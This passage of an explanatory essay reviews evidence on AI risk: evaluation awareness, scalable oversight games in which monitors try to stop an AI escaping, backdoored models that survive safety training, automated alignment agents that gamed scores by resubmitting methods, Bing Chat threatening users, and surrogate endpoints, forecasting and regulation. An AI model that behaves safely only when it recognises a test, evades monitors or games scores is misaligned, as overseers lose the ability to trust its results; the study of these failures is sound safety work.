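| 6 | Not yet tested | 85% | 20% |

Both hypotheses fit everything the company has seen and predict the same result for the fourth generation, so a million more tests on the first four generations would not change the odds between them. In the earlier formula for how many observations a Bayesian needs, K is zero. Running the same tests on the fifth generation might not help either, because models that recognised the tests would keep passing them.

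The company's decision could depend on which hypothesis is correct. If it needs a success rate of at least 80 per cent at the sixth generation, it should go ahead only if the chance of a collapse is below about 8 per cent. None of its test results provide evidence about that chance.

The company might foresee trouble while its models were still harmless if it instead measured how well each generation distinguishes tests from real use. If the first three generations scored 50, 55 and 65 per cent, where guessing gives 50, it would have reason to expect trouble by the fifth.

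### Whether models recognise tests

Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied how it changes with model size, using 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They used a *linear probe*, which looks for a difference in a model's internal activity between prompts that resemble a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then checked how well this difference separated the two kinds of prompt in a new set of 400.

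The resulting score, called AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Chaudhary and colleagues reported that the signal grew with model size as a power law, meaning that each doubling of size multiplies the signal by the same factor. They suggested that developers could use this to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. If they were right, the company in the example could estimate when its method would stop working.

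Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the exercise on 11 models, with more sizes from the same family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model family | Parameters | Probe score (0.5 is guessing) | Correct answers when asked (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
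| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

The smooth trend disappeared. In the Gemma family, the largest model scored lowest on both measures. In the Qwen family, the two models with the clearest internal signal answered no better than chance when asked. Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen out of their main analysis because they suspected its training data included test data. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised this particular test and found none, though their training data could still have included a good deal about AI testing in general.

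These results show that a trend across a handful of models can vanish when someone tests the sizes in between. They don't show that evaluation awareness will stay low in larger models, since the largest model in either study is much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and Manek tested only three sizes of Gemma. The company in the example would have the right kind of measurement but couldn't yet rely on it to predict a date.

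A probe also shows only that a model contains information about testing, which the model might not use. More direct evidence comes from a 2026 experiment, described by Großmann, in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts about how developers evaluate AI. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

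### Oversight of stronger systems

*Scalable oversight* is any method by which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues measured how its success depends on the gap in ability between the two sides. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a company's AI from escaping in a simulated story.

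They gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They then compared these ratings with a general Elo rating, based on which chatbots' answers people prefer. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved as their general rating rose, while opponents hardly changed. In Mafia, both sides improved, but overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved faster, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write programs that worked at all.

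Engels and colleagues used these trends to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer, and that every 100 general points add 100 points to a model's score in both roles. If overseers have no advantage over opponents of the same general ability, a single 400-point step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time and both succeed only 6 per cent of the time, so the extra step lowers the chance of success. If overseers instead have a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time and both smaller steps succeed 58 per cent of the time.

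For the real games, they estimated the best achievable success rate at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, which makes the figure for Debate less impressive. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

These numbers come from simple games in which the researchers told models to act as opponents, and a model with harmful aims of its own might behave differently. Engels and colleagues also played only single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that the steps were independent. The most important assumption for transfer is that the lines stay straight. Their theory allows skill at a game to level off at both low and high ability, as it did in a simple counting game, but for these estimates they assumed that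 it wouldn't. The percentages therefore correspond to the steady decline in the example and would not reveal a collapse.

### Alignment methods on larger models

Some evidence supports the more optimistic side. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents to search for ways to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and scoring it on three to five public tests. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

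For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, these methods also reduced the fault in longer, open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. Methods that the agents had developed against only one test did not generalise.

This shows that a method can carry over when researchers apply it again to a larger model. But the small models had about 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were nowhere near dangerous. In a second experiment, closer to the situation that matters, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of some 2,400 training examples that raised the Opus model's score to 65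 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only the faults that Sonnet had been working to correct, so it provides little evidence about the model's alignment as a whole.

Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about the same limits that Chen and colleagues describe. An automated researcher can only correct faults that somebody knows how to measure. Nobody would have a test for a fault that was too rare or minor to notice in weak models, even if it became dangerous later. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

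Experiment time is another limit. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes. Some faults may appear only when a model works alone for days, and experiments on those faults would take far longer. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. T in the timing condition would then grow as the deadline approached.

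Cheating by the agents could also become a problem. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods for cheating, most often because an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Showing that something is absent

Researchers can't show that a system has no dangerous tendencies at all, which makes test results harder to use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as an evidence-of-absence problem. Alignment research has to show that a system won't do something, even under conditions nobody has tried, while most AI research has to show that a system can do something, for which one good demonstration may be enough.

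Observations can refute the claim that a model is safe but never prove it, as with the claim that all ravens are black. Safety is harder to test, though, because a model could behave differently when it is observed. A clean test result could mean that the model is safe or that it behaves safely only when tested.

Faults of this kind can survive ordinary safety training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of models with a deliberately planted fault. The models misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Several standard training methods, even in combination, could fail to remove the fault, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have missed it. Because the fault was planted, the study shows that such a fault can persist, but not how often one would arise by accident.

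Großmann cites a mathematical proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations can't in general certify that a system is aligned if the range of possible inputs is unlimited. This is a worst-case result, and Großmann accepts that researchers may be able to verify narrow properties of restricted systems. A decision doesn't require certainty, but even a statistical bound on the probability of disaster requires tests that resemble real use, and it is uncertain whether tests of a dangerous AI would.

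Clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient, but agreed standards have made claims about drugs more reliable. Navaie argues that safety research needs similar standards, above all independent checks. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent replication or an outside audit of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent, but that would still leave most results unchecked.

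### Catching and correcting failures

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is based on the idea that people may not need to know in advance that an alignment method works if they can reliably notice when it has failed. It concerns early AGI systems, with roughly the abilities of human experts.

Developers would train such a system with existing methods and examine it during training, for example by looking at its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the warning signs stopped, they would release the system gradually and keep monitoring it. If training kept failing in the same way, they would change plans.

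The proposal depends on two predictions. One is that the process will reach a system with no warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts. The other is that such a system will very probably be aligned. Anthropic isn't certain of either, but it argues that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough, in time, to avoid trial and error.

A simple calculation shows what the second prediction requires. Let a be the chance that an attempt produces an aligned system, and m the chance that the checks miss a misaligned one. If aligned systems always pass, the probability that the first system to pass is misaligned is

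(1 − a)m / [a + (1 − a)m].

| Chance that an attempt is aligned | If the checks miss 1 in 100 misaligned systems | If the checks miss 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |

Good checks are therefore enough only if alignment isn't too difficult. If developers needed dozens of attempts before a system passed, that would suggest that a was low and that they should distrust the pass. The calculation also treats m as fixed, but Anthropic points out that each round of correction creates some selection for systems that evade the checks. Developers keep removing the misaligned systems that the checks can detect and may be left with one that they can't. Anthropic thinks that excellent and varied checks might withstand thousands of rounds, while a set of only two or three checks might fail after a handful of rounds.

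Variety also matters because safeguards can fail together. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases, but if they always coincide, ten safeguards are no better than one. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that those that need few resources and are easy to add to current systems share almost all their weaknesses. They studied ways of training and designing AI rather than Anthropic's checks, but the same arithmetic applies. For example, a model that could recognise tests might pass several checks at once.

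Anthropic argued that detection is feasible by writing that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. This is encouraging, though a fault that nobody had detected would not appear in that record. Yudkowsky's example of the Viking 1 lander shows how a plan for correcting mistakes can fail. Its engineers had arranged to send it new software from Earth so they could work on problems after it landed on Mars. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so nobody could correct the error.

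With bumpers, developers have to detect a failure and retrain the system before it does something irreversible, but they no longer have to know before training whether a method will work. Correcting failures in time seems more achievable with a system at about human level, which people can still check and which would struggle to deceive every safeguard at once. It also depends on competitors and regulators allowing enough time for repeated attempts. Anthropic expects both of its predictions to become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people, because existing methods may no longer align them and they may evade checks in ways no human tester would have thought of.

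Anthropic hopes that by then the earlier systems will be doing much of the alignment research. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thinks most of the difficulty lies in this handover, because people would have to know that the AIs were doing the research well. The commenter notes that the handover could itself count as the first critical try. On that view, the critical try may begin when people can no longer check the research themselves, even if no system is yet strong enough to take control.

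## Getting evidence sooner, and how long it stays valid

People who can't wait for an outcome can sometimes observe something earlier that predicts it. A doctor measures blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a stroke, and a school looks at test scores instead of following its pupils into middle age. Such an *early indicator* shortens the evidence time T if it is reliable. If it isn't, people may act on a wrong answer.

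### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

Medical researchers use the term *surrogate endpoint* for an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved heart attack survivors. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and some patients then have frequent extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths too.

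The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began to test this in 1987 by comparing several of the drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths among patients taking encainide or flecainide, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. About 1,500 patients had taken either one of these two drugs or a placebo, for an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the two drugs multiplied the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat by about 3.6 and from any cause by about 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators then tested a third drug, but stopped in 1992 because it also increased deaths.

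The effect of a drug on deaths has two parts:

total effect = effect through the extra beats + effect by any other route.

Suppose suppressing the extra beats would prevent 2 deaths per 100 patients, but the drug also disturbs the heart's rhythm in other ways, causing 5. A doctor who monitors only the extra beats would see them decrease but miss the harm. Alternatively, the extra beats might have been a sign of a damaged heart, not a cause of death. Suppressing them would then have neither prevented nor caused deaths, so the drugs must have caused the additional deaths in the trial in some other way.

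### Combining several early results

A single measurement can easily miss part of what a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method uses two datasets. One comes from an experiment too recent to show the long-run outcome, and contains only who received the treatment and how participants were doing soon afterwards. The other contains people's early results and long-run outcomes, but doesn't need to include who was treated.

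Researchers first use the older data to work out how well the early results predict the long-run outcome. For a job-training programme, a post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog writes this step as

employment after 9 years = a + b₁ × (employment in quarter 1) + … + b₆ × (employment in quarter 6) + error.

They then use the equation to predict the long-run outcome for everyone in the new experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*, and the estimated effect of the treatment is the difference between the average prediction for treated people and the average for everyone else. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If the older data associate each maths point with a 0.5-point rise in the percentage of pupils who graduate, and each reading point with a rise of 0.25, the estimated effect on graduation is

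4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

The most demanding assumption is that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early results researchers measured. If smaller classes also made pupils more persistent, and persistence helped them graduate without raising their test scores, the estimate would be too low. Measuring more early results makes the assumption more plausible. The method also assumes that the experiment compares similar people, which random assignment ensures, and that early results predict the long-run outcome equally well in both datasets.

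A hidden cause of both early and late results can also mislead researchers. Motivated people, for example, may be more likely to have a job both after six months and after nine years. The equation's estimate of the early job's effect would then include some of the effect of motivation, exaggerating the benefit of a programme that places everyone in a job quickly. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change to an online service could even raise short-term engagement while reducing the number of customers who stay, a reversal known as the *surrogate paradox*. Statisticians are working on corrections for hidden causes, including the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

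Neither dataset shows both who was treated and their long-run outcomes, so researchers can't use them to test the main assumption. They can test it on old programmes whose results are complete. Athey and colleagues did this with a Californian job-training experiment that followed people at four sites for nine years. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them from Riverside's early results and the other three sites' records. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to produce an estimate close to the actual long-run effect. For average employment, the estimate's standard error was 35 per cent smaller than with the full nine years of data. Matching that precision with the full data would take about 2.4 times as many participants. The estimate is more precise because it leaves out much of the variation in people's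 later outcomes that is unrelated to the programme.

The programme's managers could therefore have had a good estimate after a year and a half. But researchers needed the full nine years of records to show that a year and a half was enough, and a programme that taught different skills might need longer. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have worked in several earlier studies, so that researchers don't have to rely on one success.

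Businesses have a similar problem, since many of their experiments last only a week or two. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that some multiply the short-run effect on a measure by a conversion factor. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. Targeting customers using only revenue from the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice.

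All of these methods need earlier cases whose final outcomes are known. Thousands of people finished job training years ago, but we know of no past civilisations that built very capable AI, so we can't check how many survived. People therefore have to use their judgement to connect early signs of that risk to the final outcome.

### Early questions about a distant risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which early signs would change people's minds about the danger from AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 who were worried about AI were all experts in relevant fields. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical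 worried participant spent 31.

Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined in the study as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. At the start, the median estimates were 25 per cent in the worried group and 0.1 per cent in the sceptical one. By the end, they were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

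The two groups also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts, usually by 2030. The institute scored each question for "value of information", meaning how much the answer is expected to change a forecast, not how much it would improve a decision. In one example, a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25 per cent and the chance of a certain event at 20 per cent. If the event happens, she will lower her estimate of the risk to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7 per cent.

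We can measure her uncertainty by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is highest when p is one half and zero when she is certain. At 25 per cent it is 0.811. After she learns the answer, it will be on average

0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297) ≈ 0.769.

The question therefore removes about 5 per cent of her uncertainty. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

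A question can be informative to both groups without bringing them closer together. One of the questions expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics more, while several more years without one would reassure the worried group. The median pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer was expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

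That figure is an average over both possible answers. A sceptic who thinks a dangerous finding is unlikely will expect to change her mind very little, even if the finding would alarm her. The actual change in 2030 could therefore be much larger than 1.2 points. But people who have to decide before then can't count on the two sides agreeing by 2030.

Much of the disagreement concerned events after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

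Some decisions may not require forecasters to agree. One sceptic said that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. If that is right, policymakers can choose those policies without knowing which of the two figures is correct. But the median sceptic's forecast of 0.12 per cent might still call for different policies.

A second study looked for better questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts. These were the five highest-scoring questions in a comparison with popular questions from forecasting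 websites:

| Event | Deadline | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale, and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic freedoms or access to money | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
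| It becomes feasible to make pathogens that could cause extinction | 2030 | 1.37% |

The best of the popular questions scored only 0.28 per cent. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Still, the best interview question would remove less than 4 per cent of the forecasters' uncertainty, and the event that would answer the highest-scoring question overall is a disaster.

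The scores also depend on a small and unusual group. The eight superforecasters were fairly sceptical about AI risk, and they made many of their forecasts very quickly. The worried experts cared more about whether researchers had aligned advanced AI.

Most of these questions will take years to resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series invited the public to forecast four of the most informative ones. McCaslin and colleagues expect the first results in 2030, when they hope to check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted. Some events could happen earlier. The question about power-seeking AI, for example, covers hacking among other behaviours, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the question also requires that developers try to disable or destroy the AI, and it includes a $5 million cost threshold, so the incident doesn't clearly resolve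 it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Sometimes evidence is late because the people who have it keep it to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that occasionally threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other developers therefore couldn't learn much from the incident.

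Governments can shorten the wait by requiring companies to produce and share evidence. If companies have to test models before release and publish the results, people can learn about some dangers before anyone is exposed to them. Incident reports come later, but they can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. Outside researchers can look for problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to find. Testing a model's safeguards often means breaking them, which may violate the company's terms of use. A legal *safe harbour* would protect researchers who do this responsibly.

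Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had adopted nearly all of them at least in part by February 2025, while the United Kingdom had adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI.

Casper and colleagues propose these measures partly in response to people who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. When California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) similarly argued that policies involving a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can prevent people from ever getting the evidence. They distinguish *substantive*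 rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring records. Because records can supply missing evidence, weak evidence is a reason to require them sooner, even if it may also be a reason to postpone a ban.

The delay can mean that the timing condition isn't met. Suppose a ban on a type of AI must be working by year 6 and would take one year to introduce, and researchers need three years of company records to find out whether that type of AI is harmful. If companies start keeping records in year 1, the answer comes in year 4 and the ban can start in year 5. If legislators wait until year 3 for evidence that records are necessary, the answer comes in year 6 and the ban starts in year 7, a year too late.

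Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to publish, and researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure. A good record can also mislead when failures are rare. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues caution that people who ask for evidence-based AI policy hold a wide range of views, and a company's interest in delay doesn't show that its doubts are mistaken.

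The disagreement is partly about who should have to act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* also favours testing, monitoring and incident reporting, but Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in them. They want the law to require such measures, because a company has reason not to record dangers when the records could later be used against it in court.

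Casper and colleagues may underestimate the cost of registering models, which they call practically negligible. Record-keeping takes time from staff who might otherwise work on safety, and companies can comply by producing long reports that say very little. Casper and colleagues expect scrutiny by the public and the courts to discourage such reports. Researchers may be unable to start work on a question without good records, though even good records might not settle it before a decision is due.

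### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Even when officials get an answer quickly, it may describe an AI system people no longer use. One of the most careful studies of AI risk has this problem. Language models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners in a laboratory.

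The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in research. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

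The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

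The trial was too small because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would need about 380 people in each group, nearly five times as many as this trial had.

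Other results suggest that the models helped a little. 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded.

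Intermediate steps are another early indicator. People who got further might have finished with more time, or might only have reached the difficult part sooner. Scores on written tests are also a surrogate for practical help, but they were a poor guide here. Participants often failed to get correct advice from the models about genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, and a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe.

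### When findings expire

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Participants started the trial with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They also had access to GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. By the time the paper appeared, the same companies had released Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR's time horizon was roughly six times as long for Opus 4.6 as for o3. Neither that comparison nor the trial measures how much more the newer models would help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the greatest risk from the best models.

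Meeting the deadline is therefore not enough. The finding also has to apply to the systems in use when people act on it. If V is how long a finding stays valid after researchers collect the data, then

publication time + lead time ≤ V.

If a new generation of models makes a finding obsolete after four months, and the finding takes six months to publish, it will be obsolete before anyone outside the research team can read it.

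Most findings lose their value gradually. Suppose that each new generation of models changes the true effect by an unpredictable factor, typically about 1.3 in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty about the effect after k generations is

√(s² + kω²),

where s is the uncertainty in the original study and ω the typical change per generation. For the estimate that models multiply success by 1.4, s is about 0.32 and ω is 0.25. After four generations, the range of 0.74 to 2.62 has widened to roughly 0.4 to 4.5. If newer models are usually more helpful, the whole range should also move upwards.

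Some findings stay valid much longer. The heart trial is more than 35 years old, but it still supports a warning against giving flecainide to certain patients after a heart attack, because neither the drug nor the human heart has changed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues, however, that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions, who were not in the trial.

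In AI, evidence that a model can do something usually lasts longer than evidence that it can't. If the laboratory trial had shown that mid-2025 models made novices far more successful, we could reasonably have expected at least as much from later models with the same access. But the trial found little or no benefit, and that isn't a good reason to expect the same of later models. Findings about the tasks may also last. People without AI will probably still struggle with the same steps, so later researchers can use the internet group's results to plan a trial of a suitable size.

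Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy should rely on continuous testing rather than a single judgement about current models. Repeating the trial would show whether the benefit from AI is growing. Each round would include its own group without AI, so researchers could separate the effect of better models from changes in the participants or the internet.

Repeating trials can reduce uncertainty only so far, because older results lose relevance as the effect changes. If the effect never changed, combining more trials would reduce the uncertainty towards zero. With the changes assumed above, and one trial of the same size for each generation, it never falls below about 73 per cent of the uncertainty in a single trial. Larger trials would help more, but they take longer to organise. An indicator can also reach the top of its range, as METR's time horizon did when models began to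 complete its longest tasks.

Researchers could publish sooner. If Hong and colleagues had released preliminary results a month after the last session, the trial would have been about three months old at publication, counting from its first day, instead of nearly eight. But a government that took a year to introduce new rules would still be acting on evidence about 15 months old, instead of 20.

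## Gaining time: pauses and limits on pace

Better indicators and faster reporting shorten the evidence time. If the answer would still come too late, people can try to postpone the deadline. A court can grant an extension, and a city can raise an old sea wall to delay the date by which it needs a new barrier. AI companies could pause, stopping work on making their best models more capable for a time, or they could keep improving them more slowly. Supporters call both *pacing*.

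### When a pause buys an answer

A pause can slow down the very evidence it was meant to make room for. Take the planner whose answer needs 6 years on average and whose window stays open for 3. Her chance of getting the answer before the window closes is λ/(λ + δ), or 1/3. Suppose a pause doubles the average window to 6 years but also stops most of the experiments, so that learning continues at a third of its former rate. The answer now takes 18 years on average, and her chance is

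(1/18) / (1/18 + 1/6) = 1/4.

She has twice as long but is less likely to find out. If a pause multiplies the average window by k and the rate of learning by f, it improves her chance only when k × f is greater than 1. Doubling the window therefore leaves her chance unchanged if the rate of learning falls by half.

| Rate of learning during the pause, compared with before | Mean evidence time | Chance of an answer in time, with the window doubled |
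|---|---|---|
| One third | 18 years | 25% |
| Half | 12 years | 33% |
| Unchanged | 6 years | 50% |
| Double | 3 years | 67% |

With a lead time of one year, a longer window is worth more, and the pause breaks even when about 39 per cent of the learning survives.

How much people can still learn during a pause depends on where the evidence comes from. While a city postpones its sea barrier, the sea keeps rising and the record of its level keeps growing. During a pause in AI training, researchers could keep studying existing models and their effects on users, but they couldn't test whether an alignment method still works on a new generation of models. Learning might speed up if companies moved staff and computers from building models to studying them.

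The discussion so far covers only the value of learning. A pause can also avoid harm directly by keeping a dangerous system out of use, or give people time to build defences that would help whatever the answer turns out to be. Someone could reasonably support a pause for either reason, even if they learned nothing from it.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption, society learns only by waiting, which favours going slowly, while in Joshua Gans's model it learns only by using the technology, which can favour going faster. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. A firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and can never scale it back down. Evidence comes from increasing the scale and from the passage of time, and some of it may require both,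 like a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years.

The firm may know more than the regulator. It also takes bigger risks than society would want, either because other people bear some of the harm or because the firm keeps an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she ran it herself, with only the evidence she has, and makes that the maximum. Below that, the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax. The limit changes as new evidence comes in.

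Suppose that full deployment is worth 1 a year to society if the technology is good and −3 if it is harmful, that smaller deployments have proportionally smaller effects, and that the chance of harm is 30 per cent. Two years of full deployment have an expected value of 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. Suppose also that a year at a quarter of full scale would reveal the truth. The regulator can then allow a quarter in the first year and full deployment only after a good result, which is worth

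0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.425.

The last term is included because the firm can't withdraw the quarter it has already deployed. If the truth would come out within a year anyway, the regulator should allow no deployment in the first year, and she can expect 0.7.

A firm that bears only a third of the harm would rather deploy fully at once, and the limit stops it. But if the firm privately learns at the start that the technology is harmful, it would lose money on any deployment, so it chooses to stay below the limit, and society does better than the regulator expected.

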